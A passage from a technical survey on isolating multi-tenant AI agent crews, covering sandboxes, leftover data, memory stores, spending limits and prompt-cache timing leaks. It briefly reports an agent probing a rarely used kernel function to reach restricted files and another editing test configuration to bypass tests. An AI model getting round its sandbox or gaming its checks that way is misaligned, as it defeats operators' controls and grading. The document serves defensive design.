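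None of the five boundaries separates one customer from another, so a team using only this taxonomy could miss the main risk in a multi-tenant crew. The taxonomy does include the outside world, which the procedure's basic list of parties omits. People who write web pages and emails belong on that list with the lowest trust. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) ranks sources of instructions in the order developer, operator, user and environment, and finds that most agents implicitly treat the environment as highly trusted.

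*Agents of Chaos* (2026) identifies two more crossings worth checking, one from memory into a session and the other from an extension registry to the developer who installs an extension. The second happens before any customer sends a request, so tracing requests through the running system would not reveal it.

### Whether one sandbox around the crew is enough

Whether a team thinks of an agent as an untrusted program or as an operating system matters most when it decides whether to put a single sandbox around everything. If the agent is just another untrusted program, confining it looks like a complete solution. If it is an operating system, a single sandbox protects everything outside it, but the tools inside can still open each other's files.

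Li and colleagues conclude that sandboxing the agent changes none of their verdicts about protection inside it. Pirch and colleagues start from the other analogy and reach a similar practical conclusion, that isolating tool execution is not enough without separate contexts, clear trust boundaries, least privilege and tamper-resistant logs. *AgentKernel* proposes two layers, in which the ordinary kernel keeps control of memory and devices, and an agent kernel above it controls who may act on whose behalf and what may enter the model's context.

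Sandboxes around whole agents can still be useful, depending on whether customers share them. AWS's *Agent deployment models* uses two older cloud terms to distinguish siloed agents, where each tenant has a fully isolated deployment, from pooled agents, which tenants share. A single sandbox around a pooled crew leaves all 50 customers exposed to each other. If each customer instead has a siloed crew in its own sandbox, a failure inside one sandbox mostly harms that customer, even if the agent has none of the protections that Li and colleagues found missing.

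Even a siloed crew has a gap if its tools call shared services, because each sandbox has to let `query_sales` contact the database, whichever customer number the model has chosen. The tool's authority therefore has to be decided separately from the sandbox. To close the gap, Baig and colleagues argue for removing the tenant's identity from the arguments the model can write and enforcing it below the agent.

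### Measuring reach

Reach gives a simple way to compare such designs. If *T* is the set of tenants and *R* the set of resources that the company holds for each, the reach of a tool call *c* is

reach(*c*) = the number of pairs (*t*, *r*) in *T* × *R* that *c* can read or change if it is compromised.

"Compromised" means the worst case, in which an attacker chooses every argument and, for a tool that runs code, the code as well. The crew's tools start from very different values:

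| Tool | Pairs it can read or change | Reach |
|---|---|---|
| `fetch_page`, limited to public pages | None | 0 |
| `query_sales` | Database rows of 50 customers | 50 |
| `send_mail`, with one password for all mailboxes | Mailboxes of 50 customers | 50 |
| `run_script` | All four resources of 50 customers | 200 |

The crew's starting value is 200, the most pairs a single call can reach. Adding the tools' values would count some pairs twice, since `run_script` can already access the database and the mailboxes. A sales query for customer 17 needs only one pair.

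A team can work out reach from credentials, file permissions and network rules without guessing how often attacks succeed. That is its main advantage, but it also makes reach an incomplete measure of risk. Suppose one design has a reach of 200 and a 0.01 percent chance of compromise each month, while another has a reach of 4 and a 5 percent chance. If a compromise exposes every pair within reach, the expected number of exposed pairs per month is 0.02 for the first design and 0.2 for the second. The second design has the higher expected loss, even though a compromise of the first would expose 50 times as many pairs.

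Reach also doesn't measure how sensitive each resource is. A folder of published price lists counts as much as a mailbox of contracts, and reading a file counts as much as deleting it. A team that can estimate sensitivity could assign each pair a weight and add up the weights, but it should also keep the plain count because the weights are easy to dispute.

The count also covers only what the compromised call does directly. It omits, for example, what later sessions may do because of a false note the call planted in agent memory. Reach excludes anything outside the tenants' resources, such as the host machine or the company's model account.

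Finally, the number depends on how the team divides its resources. If it listed sales rows and contact rows separately, the same crew would have five resources per customer and a reach of 250, with no change in what an attacker could access. The team can compare two designs only if it uses the same resource list for both.

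## Choosing where tool code runs

A sandbox removes most of the access that gives `run_script` its reach of 200. The sandbox's reliability depends largely on how much it still shares with the host, the machine it runs on.

Following one system call through each kind of sandbox shows what that sandbox shares. Suppose the coder, working for customer 17, writes a script that opens `/work/17/sales.csv`. With no sandbox, Python passes the path to the kernel in a system call. The kernel checks the file's permissions against the process's user account, then returns a file descriptor, a number the script uses to read the file. A request for customer 23's file, `/work/23/sales.csv`, succeeds in the same way.

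### A restricted process

The lightest option is to run the script as an ordinary process with fewer rights. If each customer's scripts run under a separate user account, the kernel blocks customer 17's script from opening customer 23's file because the file belongs to another account.

Linux can restrict the process further. A feature called seccomp runs a small filter before each system call and can refuse the call based on its type or numeric arguments. The filter receives a path only as a memory address, so it can block all file opening but can't restrict it to certain folders. Landlock, a newer feature, can restrict access by folder. The process gives the kernel a list of allowed folders, and the kernel then enforces that list on the process and everything it starts. The call for customer 17's file passes both checks, and the kernel's ordinary file code opens it.

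The main argument for this approach is speed. *Sandlock* (2026) notes that a Python call may last only 50 milliseconds, so setting up a container or virtual machine for it seems disproportionate. Its design goal is to start in under 10 milliseconds without administrator rights.

However, the script calls the host's kernel directly, so a flaw in any call the filter allows could give the script control of the machine and every customer's data on it. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* gives the same warning about the company's own sandbox runtime, which restricts processes with features built into Linux and macOS.

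Filters also break software. *Firecracker* (Agache, Brooker and colleagues, 2020) cites counts of 15 different system calls for a trivial Linux program and 224 for a typical Ubuntu installation. A developer can write a tight filter for a program whose calls are known in advance. The coder writes a new program every time, so its filter has to be loose or some legitimate scripts will fail.

### A container

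A container adds two more kernel features. Namespaces give a group of processes its own set of files, process numbers and network interfaces. Control groups, or cgroups, limit how much memory and processor time those processes can use.

For code in customer 17's container, the kernel looks up the path in the container's own file tree. If the operator has attached only customer 17's folder, no path in that tree leads to customer 23's. The kernel then opens the file, and this same kernel serves every other container.

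Docker's standard settings block only 44 of Linux's more than 350 system calls, so operators often harden them. Anthropic's sample configuration removes the special privileges of the administrator account, makes system files read-only, disconnects the network, and caps the container at 2 GB of memory and 100 processes. Operators can also add a stricter seccomp filter. These settings narrow the script's access to the kernel, but the container still shares that kernel with the host.

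A flaw in a shared kernel can do damage without an attacker. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes the platform on which the Chinese company DeepSeek trains and tests its agents. One agent ran an ordinary text search over the whole file tree and happened to read a file that triggered a kernel bug, which crashed the kernel. Such a crash stops every container on the same kernel.

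Most Linux software runs in containers. The exceptions are programs that load drivers, change kernel settings or need a different operating system.

### gVisor's user-space kernel

gVisor, an open-source sandbox from Google, puts a second kernel between the script and the host. This kernel, the Sentry, is an ordinary program that reimplements Linux's system calls in Go, a language that prevents most memory errors.

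When the script opens `sales.csv`, the call goes to the Sentry instead of the host kernel. According to gVisor's *Security Model*, the Sentry can't open host files itself unless an option called directfs is on. Without directfs, it sends the request to the Gofer, a companion process that manages the container's files. The Gofer opens the file and returns a file descriptor, which the Sentry uses to read the data for the script.

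The script's system calls therefore never reach the host kernel directly, although the kernel still does work for the Sentry and the Gofer. In *Blending Containers and Virtual Machines*, Anjali, Caraza-Harter and Swift (2020) counted 237 system calls that the Sentry offered to programs and 53 that it could make to the host. An attacker who found a flaw in the Sentry would get its limited rights and would need a second flaw, in the host kernel, to go further. gVisor offers little protection against flaws in the processor.

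Software fails if it needs a kernel feature that gVisor's developers haven't reimplemented. This is less of a problem than it used to be. Perot and Chen (2026), in *Multi-Agent gVisor Isolation (MAGI)*, ran three different agents, the Chrome browser and even Docker inside gVisor sandboxes. Docker needed extra settings, and one group of containers couldn't find each other by name, so Perot and Chen gave each container a fixed address. Large deployments run into more of these problems. Tencent, which runs gVisor sandboxes by the million, found that checking compatibility by hand didn't scale and turned to AI agents to analyze the failures (gVisor, 2026).

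### A microVM

A microVM is a small virtual machine with its own kernel, built to start quickly and use little memory. Firecracker, which AWS developed for its Lambda service, creates microVMs. Kata Containers isolates containers in a similar way, by running each one in a lightweight virtual machine.

In a microVM, the kernel inside the VM, called the guest kernel, handles the script's entire system call. It finds `sales.csv` in its own file system on a virtual disk. If the data isn't in memory yet, the guest asks the virtual disk for a numbered block, and the Firecracker process on the host reads that block from one large file. The host never handles the name `sales.csv`. Agache and colleagues chose to pass blocks rather than files because file systems are large and complex, and passing blocks keeps much of the host kernel's file-handling code away from the guest.

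The microVMs on a machine still share its processor, the host kernel's virtualization code, and any flaws in Firecracker. Firecracker has about 50,000 lines of code, while QEMU, the usual program for this job, has more than 1.4 million. Each microVM gets its own Firecracker process, which a wrapper called the jailer locks into a restricted environment before the guest starts, so an attacker who took over that process would still have to escape the jail. Processor flaws are harder to contain, since timing differences can leak data between programs on the same chip. For public clouds, Agache and colleagues recommend switching off hyper-threading, which lets one processor core run two programs at once.

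The Firecracker paper found no Linux software that failed in a microVM, apart from programs that need particular hardware. Firecracker can't run Windows, however, and at the time it offered no graphics processor. Compatibility is harder to achieve on developers' own computers. *SideKernel* (2026) ran 23 tests of everyday capabilities on five microVM sandboxes for coding agents on macOS. Its own sandbox and one other each passed 19 tests, and the other three each passed 12.

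### WebAssembly

WebAssembly is a portable program format. A runtime translates the program into machine code and confines it to its own block of memory. The program can't make system calls; it can only call functions that the runtime gives it.

The usual function for opening a file takes a handle to a folder and a path within that folder. If the runtime has given the program a handle only to customer 17's folder, the program cannot name customer 23's. The runtime checks the path and then makes the real system call.

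Customers' programs share the runtime and often the process around it. If one process runs programs for all 50 customers, a flaw in the runtime can expose every customer's memory. Agache and colleagues considered using a language's runtime to separate several customers' programs within one process, and concluded that this gives up compatibility and resistance to timing attacks. AWS couldn't use this approach because Lambda has to run any Linux program.

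Coders have to recompile existing programs to run them in WebAssembly. Python packages with compiled parts need special builds, and scripts that start other programs usually fail. WebAssembly therefore suits small, fixed tools, such as a file-format parser, better than scripts a model has just written. shayon.dev's *Let's discuss sandbox isolation* (2026) warns that people call containers, microVMs and WebAssembly modules all "isolated", although their boundaries and ways of failing are fundamentally different.

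### What isolation costs

Published start-up times for Firecracker differ by a factor of almost 20. Agache and colleagues give the best-known figure, stating that a microVM starts running application code in less than 125 milliseconds and adds less than 5 MB of memory. They used a machine with 48 processor cores and 384 GB of memory, and gave each microVM one virtual processor, 256 MB of memory, a stripped-down kernel and no network. They stopped the timer when the guest kernel started its first program.

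Those conditions are favorable. A network connection added about 20 milliseconds, and Ubuntu's standard kernel added 900. The measured memory overhead, however, was only about 3 MB. Anthropic still quotes the 125 milliseconds and 5 MB in its current guide, though both figures date from 2020.

The slowest figure comes from *Goldilocks Isolation* (2025), a paper about a competing product, Edera. The paper compared systems for running containers, so its timings probably covered much more than booting a kernel. More recent work focuses on avoiding the start altogether. *Readie* (2026) studied 6,833 agent sessions and found that sandboxes start slowly mainly because they download container images and packages on demand. It proposes restoring a snapshot, a saved copy of a sandbox that already has the packages. *Blink and it's back* (Chen, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) measured how long it takes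 to restore a running gVisor sandbox with 2 GiB of memory. Google Cloud's GKE Agent Sandbox, a service for running agents' code, keeps a pool of sandboxes ready.

| Source | What the time covers | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Agache and colleagues, 2020 | Booting a minimal Firecracker microVM | Under 0.125 s |
| *Goldilocks Isolation*, 2025 | Starting a container: Docker / gVisor / Kata / Firecracker | 0.57 / 0.68 / 1.9 / 2.4 s |
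| *Readie*, 2026 | Restoring a snapshot with packages installed | 0.29–0.42 s |
| Chen and colleagues, 2026 | Restoring a gVisor sandbox from disk / from cached memory | 0.94 / 0.07 s |
| Google Cloud, undated | Handing out a sandbox from the pool | Within 0.2 s in 90% of cases |

Once a sandbox is running, it slows file and network operations but has almost no effect on pure computation. Anjali and colleagues measured about the same processor speed in containers, gVisor and Firecracker as without isolation. According to Anthropic's guide, simple system calls take about twice as long under gVisor, and programs that constantly open and close files can run 10 to 200 times slower. Firecracker's disk access was also slow in 2020, at about 13,000 small reads per second on hardware capable of more than 340,000. Agache and colleagues expected to remove this limit.

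For many agents, these delays are small compared with the time spent waiting for the model. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes a set of healthcare agents, reports that gVisor added 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new network connection and 20 to 40 percent overhead to sequential file reads, while a model response took 500 to 3,000 milliseconds. The delays can matter more for a coding agent that compiles a large project, because it may open thousands of small files between two responses. A team should time its own tools before deciding whether to use gVisor.

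Memory usually limits how many sandboxes fit on a machine. At 5 MB of overhead each, 1,000 microVMs need 5 GB. If each guest also has 256 MB for its own use, that adds 256 GB, so the overhead is about 2 percent of the total. MicroVMs use more memory than containers mainly because a guest tends to keep memory it no longer needs, and often keeps a second copy of file data that the host has already stored. Huang and colleagues report stable operation with 3,200 containers or 800 microVMs on one machine, though neither number is a hard limit.

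Huang and colleagues cut peak memory use by 40 percent by letting microVMs share one copy of common files. Agache and colleagues advise public clouds against sharing files, because one tenant can use timing to learn what another has read. Huang and colleagues run DeepSeek's own training jobs, so this risk is smaller for them than for a company with 50 customers.

### One sandbox per call, per session or per tenant

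A team also has to decide how long each sandbox runs and who shares it. If a session makes 30 tool calls and each call starts a new microVM in 125 milliseconds, startup takes a total of 30 × 0.125 = 3.75 seconds. Using one microVM for the whole session reduces that to 0.125 seconds.

| One sandbox for each | Start-up time for 30 calls | Highest reach | What a compromised call can tamper with later |
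|---|---|---|---|
| Tool call | 3.75 s | 1, if the call needs one resource | Nothing inside the sandbox |
| Session | 0.125 s | 4 | Later calls in the session |
| Tenant | At most 0.125 s | 4 | All of that customer's later sessions |

The values for reach apply when each sandbox holds only the files and passwords that its customer or call needs. The boundary does not ensure this.

At 0.5 to 3 seconds each, 30 model responses take 15 to 90 seconds, so the extra 3.75 seconds for fresh microVMs would add only 4 to 25 percent. With the 2.4-second start from *Goldilocks Isolation*, 30 starts would take 72 seconds, which could be several times as long as the model responses take. The choice therefore depends on the start-up time on the team's own system.

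A stronger objection to using a new sandbox for each call is that it loses earlier work. The coder installs a package in one call, edits a file in the next and runs the tests in a third, so something has to copy the package and the edited file into each new sandbox. Huang and colleagues keep state between calls for this reason, and their microVMs last a median of 15.5 minutes. About 90 percent of their sandboxes use no more than 5 percent of the processor capacity they request, because they spend most of their time waiting for the model. *TideSand* (2026) describes several systems that let other sandboxes use this idle capacity.

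A sandbox per tenant saves the most set-up work because packages and files stay in place between sessions, but anything harmful stays too. A script that an attacker controlled on Monday can leave a modified package that runs on Thursday, perhaps for a different employee of customer 17. Reach is 4 in both cases, so the count doesn't reflect this difference.

For the 50-customer crew, one sandbox per session is the best default. A fresh sandbox per call is worth using for tools that keep no state and read risky material, such as a converter for email attachments. A sandbox per tenant makes sense when a customer needs a lasting environment and all its users trust one another.

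AWS Lambda combines some of these choices. Each microVM serves one function of one customer and handles one request at a time, but it can serve many requests in a row and live for up to 12 hours. To hide start-up time, Lambda keeps a few microVMs booted and empty. The average number it needs is the rate of new sandboxes multiplied by the time each takes to start. At eight new sandboxes per second, that is one if each starts in 125 milliseconds, or about 19 if each takes 2.4 seconds. Empty sandboxes have never held a customer's data, so they carry none of the risks of reusing a warm one.

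### Whether a hardened container is enough

Engineers disagree about whether tenants need separate kernels or whether well-configured containers are enough. Amazon Science's *How AWS's Firecracker virtual machines work* (2020) says that containers don't isolate customers strongly from one another. *Tracekit Box* (2026), which gives every job its own microVM, argues that "a kernel bug in one container is a bug in all of them." Anthropic, by contrast, considers a shared kernel acceptable under some threat models, and recommends gVisor or a separate virtual machine to those who need kernel-level isolation.

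Some measurements seem to favor containers. *A Fresh Look at the Architecture and Performance of Contemporary Isolation Platforms* (2021) judged platforms partly by how much of the host kernel's code they used. By that standard Kata was no more secure than ordinary containers, and it was slower. Anjali and colleagues ran the same small benchmarks on several platforms and counted the lines of kernel code that each one used:

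| Platform (2020) | System calls it can make to the host | Lines of host kernel code used |
|---|---|---|
| No isolation | All | 63,163 |
| Linux container | All but 44 | 90,595 |
| gVisor | 53 | 91,161 |
| Firecracker | 36 | 77,392 |

gVisor used slightly more kernel code than a container did, even though it exists to keep programs away from the kernel. But these are the lines that well-behaved benchmarks happened to use. A hostile script can choose its calls. In a container it can try about 300 of them with any arguments it likes, whereas in gVisor or a microVM it has to work through an intermediary that makes only a few dozen. Agache and colleagues cite a finding that only 3 percent of kernel bugs are in frequently used code. If so, access to rarely used calls matters more than the total number of lines. Anjali and colleagues themselves call their counts only a hint about security.

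A separate kernel does not guarantee isolation either. gVisor notes that the code that emulates a virtual machine's devices can be more complex than a simple system call, and that flaws in it are just as serious.

Asking who else uses the kernel settles much of the dispute. If all 50 customers' sessions run in containers on one machine, a kernel flaw can expose up to 200 pairs. If each customer has a virtual machine, with each session in its own container inside it, the same flaw exposes at most 4 pairs, all belonging to one customer. Lambda used this arrangement before Firecracker. Huang and colleagues also run their containers inside virtual machines, as a second barrier between untrusted code and the hardware.

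A hardened container is therefore enough when a single tenant has the kernel to itself. It can also be enough for a fixed tool with a tight filter, such as a file converter that the company wrote, as long as someone installs kernel updates promptly. Neither condition holds for scripts that a model writes for 50 customers after reading the open web. Agents can also try to get around restrictions. When Huang and colleagues restricted access to certain files, one agent tried to reach them through a little-used kernel function and damaged the file system so badly that it shut down.

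Customers who don't trust each other should have separate kernels, and for most purposes a gVisor kernel counts as a separate one. gVisor's developers give similar advice. Whoever takes over a program in a sandbox gets everything that sandbox can access, so different customers' work should run in different sandboxes.

### What hosted services use

A team that rents sandboxes gets the isolation method its provider chose. *Tracekit Box* reports that E2B, one of the services CrewAI suggests, uses Firecracker. Modal, another of those services, advertises isolation by virtual machine or gVisor. GKE Agent Sandbox supports gVisor and lets customers use Kata instead. All three services put a virtual machine or gVisor between the customer's code and the host kernel, which is good evidence that companies selling to strangers don't consider plain containers sufficient.

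Companies that run only their own jobs have more freedom to choose. Tencent uses gVisor throughout the training system it describes. DeepSeek chooses by task. It reuses containers for short calculations, and it uses ordinary containers for most software work, Firecracker for security-sensitive tasks, and full virtual machines for systems such as Android.

Customers can't tell which of these they are getting from the word "sandbox" in a product's name. Agent Sandbox, an open-source project for the container manager Kubernetes, has a Sandbox interface for creating and managing long-running workloads. The project's *gVisor Isolation* describes gVisor as a way to harden these workloads, so an operator who doesn't add it may be running ordinary containers.

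## Keeping files, memory and computing capacity apart

Even a strong boundary around running code doesn't protect data left behind when a session ends. A microVM keeps customer 17's script away from customer 23's files while both sessions are running. But if customer 23's next session starts in the microVM that customer 17 used, customer 17's sales figures may still be in the temporary folder.

### Clearing storage before reuse

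Testers who tried to break into shared computers between about 1969 and 1973 found this problem in main memory. According to the US National Computer Security Center's *Object Reuse Guide*, systems typically didn't clear a user's working memory at the end of a session, so whoever received that memory next could read it. A user could keep requesting memory and searching what was left in it. To counter this, the Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria, which the US Defense Department adopted as a standard in 1985, included a requirement called object reuse, under which a system must make the previous user's information inaccessible before it gives storage to a new user.

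The system can clear storage when one user releases it or when the next user receives it. Both methods satisfy the requirement, but the second leaves old data in a pool of free storage, which the system has to protect. The guide also lists places that designers overlook, such as rarely used processor registers, and caches that can still supply a file after its owner has deleted it. It recommends starting with the objects that users see and tracing each one to every place where the system stores it.

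For the 50-customer crew, this tracing may turn up copies of customer 17's sales figures in the workspace, a temporary file, the log of a failed query, the conversation history and a note in agent memory.

| Storage | What a later session could find | Sensible rule |
|---|---|---|
| Workspace and temporary files | Sales figures, half-finished reports | Delete with the sandbox |
| Package cache | A package that an earlier script modified | Share one read-only copy and discard each session's additions |
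| Browser profile | Cookies that still log in to a customer's account | Create a new profile for each session |
| Logs | Query results inside error messages | Send to a log outside the sandbox, labeled by customer |
| Conversation history | Requests and tool results | Load only for the customer and session that produced it |
| Agent memory | Notes about a customer, true or false | Keep in storage that belongs to one customer |

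The 1985 requirement dealt with disclosure, the risk that a new user might read old data. With agents, tampering matters just as much, because data left from one session can change what the next one does. A modified package runs as code, and a false note enters the model's input alongside the company's instructions. Agent memory is also supposed to last beyond the session, so a team can't simply clear it.

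Deleting files may not remove everything left from an old session. *CUA-Sandbox* (2026), which describes environments for training agents to use desktop software, points out that an open program can keep an old document in its buffer. The paper's reset procedure blocks input to the old session, waits for pending saves to finish, and installs a clean profile before the new session receives any input. This prevents delayed clicks from the old session from reaching the new one.

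### A session from start to finish

The simplest way to follow these rules is to make the sandbox disposable. *TenonAgent* (2026) requires that data which must survive between actions go into designated folders, so that the system can discard everything else and rebuild it from a base image. A session for customer 17 then has five steps:

1. **Create the sandbox from a clean image.** The image contains tools and packages but no customer's data. The runtime should identify it by a hash of its contents, because a label such as `latest` may refer to a different image tomorrow.
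2. **Mount only this tenant's files.** The runtime takes the customer's number from the logged-in session and attaches `/work/17`. No other customer's folder exists inside the sandbox.
3. **Run the tools.** Scripts can write to their own temporary folder and to customer 17's workspace. The conversation history stays outside, with the runtime.
4. **Export approved results.** The runtime copies out the files that the task called for, after checking their type and size.
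5. **Destroy the sandbox.** The runtime deletes its disk, processes and temporary credentials, then confirms that they are gone.

According to *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), cloud coding agents like OpenAI's Codex already give each task its own sandbox, with a separate copy of the files and its own resource limits.

A session's output leaves the sandbox through the export step, so that step should be checked properly. *Sandman* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a service that Amazon runs for training coding agents. When an agent finishes, the training program extracts its code changes and tests them in a second sandbox. It leaves out changes to test configuration files because an earlier agent had used one to bypass the tests.

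Sandbox deletion can also fail. If a customer cancels while the sandbox is still starting, the program that requested it may stop before it can clean up, leaving nothing responsible for the sandbox once it starts. In one of Amazon's stress tests, 5,904 sandboxes remained until a general cleanup at the end. Yan and colleagues fixed this by making the service that creates a sandbox responsible for deleting it, even after the requesting program has stopped. In a multi-tenant crew, an abandoned sandbox keeps a customer's files mounted, and its credentials may still work.

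Deletion also has no effect on anything outside the sandbox. *BunshinRL* (2026) notes that restoring a saved workspace can't undo external effects either. For example, if the reporter has mailed a summary to the wrong address, neither deletion nor restoration can recall it.

### Warm pools and cloned snapshots

Pools of ready sandboxes, called warm pools, and snapshots both avoid slow starts, but each can carry old data into a new session.

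A warm pool is safe as long as each sandbox serves one session and is then deleted. Returning used sandboxes to the pool recreates the old problem of uncleared free storage. Yan and colleagues tested this with 787 gradings, in which a sandbox runs tests on an agent's code, and planted leftovers from earlier work in some of them. A plain reset between uses led to 64 wrong results, including all 60 cases that followed deliberate poisoning. There were no wrong results with a more thorough method, which recorded each sandbox's original packages, system folders, settings and processes and compared them with its state after each use.

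This is good evidence against plain resets, but weaker evidence that the thorough method is safe. The test covered only 86 tasks, so the true failure rate could be as high as 3.4 percent. The method also checks only what it recorded, and Amazon doesn't claim that the service protects against a malicious neighbor. These limits may be acceptable for a company grading its own models' code, but customers who don't trust each other should never receive each other's used sandboxes.

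The savings from pools are also modest. In Amazon's trials, a warm pool cut the typical wait for a grading sandbox from 6.2 seconds to 0.12. But it reserved about two and a half times as much processor time, and the trials didn't show that training ran faster overall.

Snapshots are faster still. In *Restoring Uniqueness in MicroVM Snapshots*, Brooker, Graf and colleagues (2021) restored a Firecracker microVM in as little as 4 milliseconds. But a snapshot contains the machine's memory, so any password in memory ends up on disk and in every restored copy. The copies also inherit open network connections, and the server at the other end treats the copies as a single client.

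Repeated random numbers are a less obvious problem. A software random number generator computes each number from an internal state, so two copies with the same state produce the same sequence. Python's `random` module, for example, sets its state when a program first imports it. Suppose the company takes a snapshot after that import and restores it for 50 sessions, each of which picks a random 64-bit name for a folder in shared storage. All 50 would pick the same name, and customer 23's files could overwrite customer 17's. With independent generators, any two given sessions would have about a 1 in 18 quintillion chance of picking the same name.

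Encryption can fail for the same reason. Several common methods need a number that never repeats with the same key. Brooker and colleagues cite a US standard that limits the chance of a repeat to one in 2³², or about one in four billion. Two copies of a snapshot could both use the same number for their first message.

Giving the restored kernel fresh randomness doesn't solve this, because many programs run their own random number generators. Brooker and colleagues proposed two remedies for Linux. In one, the program marks the memory that holds its generator's state, and the kernel erases that memory before taking the snapshot. After restoration, the generator detects the zeros and reseeds itself with fresh randomness. In the other, programs check a counter that changes whenever the system restores a snapshot. Neither remedy helps if a program generates a random number before the snapshot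 and uses it afterwards.

The safest time to take a snapshot is before the machine holds any customer data, passwords or outside connections. After restoring the snapshot, the runtime should reseed the random number generators before it connects to services and mounts the customer's files. *Aquifer* (2026) explains that the shared image must also stay read-only so that every copy starts from the same state.

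Copying a running session needs more care, because the copy also inherits permissions. *Agent libOS* (2026) gives each copy a new identity and removes permissions that have expired or been revoked since the snapshot.

Debugging is an exception, since someone replaying a session wants the same random numbers again. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026), restored copies diverged from the original run in 9 or 20 of 24 states, depending on how often simulated tools failed, because the snapshots left out the random number generator's position. Saving and restoring it removed every divergence.

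### One shared memory store or one per tenant

An agent's memory has to persist after its sandbox is gone, so it needs a different kind of separation. Many systems keep notes and documents in a store with a vector index. A company with 50 customers can put all their notes in one store and filter each search by customer, or give each customer a separate store.

A search without the filter ranks everyone's text by relevance, regardless of who has permission to read it. *Securing the Agent* measured how often this leaks data, using 300 documents belonging to three invented tenants. When one tenant's user searched for another tenant's material, 98 to 100 percent of unfiltered searches returned some of it. With the filter on, none did, even when the request included a prompt injection. These searches targeted other tenants' documents, so ordinary questions would probably leak less often. In a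 separate test on very similar documents, 52 percent of unfiltered queries leaked.

The filter added only about 19 milliseconds per search, most of it for checking the user's identity, but when it runs affects the results. Some stores find the most similar results first and then remove those that belong to other tenants. If 50 customers have equally many, equally relevant notes, a search for the top five will return on average only 0.1 notes belonging to customer 17. In the paper's test of this method, the share of relevant results that appeared in the top five fell from 100 percent with 100 pieces of text to 0.2 percent with 50,000. Stores that apply the filter during the search avoid this loss.

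The two designs differ most when someone makes a mistake:

| Design | What one search without a filter exposes | What a script with the store's password can reach |
|---|---|---|
| One store for all customers | 50 customers' notes | 50 pairs |
| One store per customer, same password | Customer 17's notes | 50 pairs |
| One store per customer, separate passwords | Customer 17's notes | 1 pair |

With separate stores, the runtime may open the wrong one. This exposes one other customer's notes, and the error is easier to notice because customer 17's own notes are missing.

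A filter can be missing in places other than search. *Memory as Middleware for Self-Improving AI Agents* (2026) argues that isolation must also cover consolidation, publication, deletion and audit. Consolidation is especially easy to overlook. A nightly job that merges similar notes runs outside any customer's session, so it has no current customer to filter by and could combine customer 17's sales figures with customer 23's in a single note.

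Two memory services show what checking every path involves. In *memorywire* (2026), a request to change a note must match both the note's number and the agent that owns it, so guessing the number isn't enough. But all operators share one password for its review interface, so tenants aren't separated there. The service in *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) replaces any agent identity the caller supplies with the one tied to the caller's credential.

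With 50 customers, giving each one a separate store is better, since 50 small collections are manageable and a missing customer filter does little harm. With 50,000 customers, the overhead may be too high. A shared store is then reasonable if one piece of code adds the filter to every operation and returns an error when no customer is set.

### Limits on processing, storage and spending

A customer can also harm others without reading their data, by using up shared resources. Most operating systems limit how much each program may consume. Agents need the same limits, plus limits on tokens and money.

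| Resource | What a runaway session does | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Processor time | Slows other scripts on the machine | A share per sandbox and a time limit per call |
| Memory | Forces the kernel to stop programs, perhaps another customer's | A maximum per sandbox |
| Processes | Prevents anyone from starting a new program | A maximum number per sandbox |
| Disk | Fills the disk that other sessions write to | A quota per customer and a cap on saved output |
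| Tokens per minute | Uses up the company's allowance with the model provider | A rate per customer |
| Spending | Uses up the company's budget | An amount per customer and a smaller one per session |

Control groups enforce the first three limits on Linux. The runtime has to enforce the last two, because the kernel doesn't track tokens.

Output needs a limit as well. When Yan and colleagues ran a command that printed endlessly, an older version of their service ran out of memory and crashed in less than ten seconds. The corrected version keeps a limited amount of output and discards the rest, so the command runs until its normal time limit.

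A hypothetical loop shows what a spending limit does. Suppose the company has a model budget of $500 a day, and each customer normally uses $6 over ten hours. As the day begins, customer 17's coder gets stuck on a failing script and retries every ten seconds. Each attempt adds 2,000 tokens to the message list, and the runtime sends the whole list back to the model. At $2 per million input tokens, with no discount for repeated text, the cost of *n* attempts is

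2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + *n*) × $2 / 1,000,000 = $0.002 × *n*(*n* + 1).

The cost grows with the square of the number of attempts, so 100 attempts cost about $20 and 400 cost about $321.

| | One shared budget of $500 | $10 for each of 50 customers |
|---|---|---|
| When the loop stops | After 80 minutes | After less than 12 minutes |
| Cost of the loop | About $460 | $9.94 |
| Customers cut off for the rest of the day | 50 | 1 |

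With equal shares, a customer with $12 of legitimate work would run out of money while other customers' shares went unused. The company could instead allow each customer $20 and keep the $500 total as a second limit. If everyone else spends the usual $6, total spending stays within $500 unless at least 15 customers reach their limit on the same day.

When a session splits its work among subagents, their budgets should come out of its own. If every new subagent received its own $10, a session could get more money by starting more subagents. *Agent libOS* avoids this by charging a copied session's budget to its parent. The runtime should also reserve the maximum cost of a call before sending it, or several agents could each spend the same remaining dollar.

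Limits on a shared outside account can let one customer's work disrupt another's in the same way. Before building its own service, Amazon's team rented sandboxes under an account with a default limit of 30 stop requests per second. When two kinds of training job ended many sessions at once, stop requests reached about 117 per second, including retries, and work timed out.

Fixed reservations waste capacity, though. On average, Amazon's sandboxes used 10.5 percent of the processor time and 1.9 percent of the memory they had reserved. Letting customers borrow idle processor time is fairly safe because the kernel can quickly take it back. Memory is harder to reclaim from a running program, so firm limits make more sense for memory.

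### Timing leaks through shared hardware and prompt caches

Customers with separate files and resource budgets may still share a processor, so timing can leak information between them. Ristenpart, Tromer and colleagues studied this on Amazon's EC2 cloud service in *Hey, You, Get Off of My Cloud* (2009). In some scenarios, spending a few dollars on virtual machines gave them a 40 percent chance of landing on the same physical server as a chosen target. They could then learn only limited information, mainly the times when the neighboring machine was busy, and they described the results as preliminary. The 40 percent figure is too old to apply to EC2 today. *AI Sandboxes* (2026) recommends dedicated hardware for sensitive work, which is worth the cost for some customers' data but probably not for quarterly sales figures.

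Prompt caches are a more direct concern for agents. When a provider reuses stored computations for a prompt's opening text, the response begins sooner, so a fast response suggests that someone recently sent that text. An attacker who tries different openings could in principle reconstruct a prompt piece by piece.

*Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 providers in September and October 2024 and found that seven shared caches among all users. At least five providers made changes after learning of the results. A year later, *CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) tested OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks and found no sharing between separate accounts.

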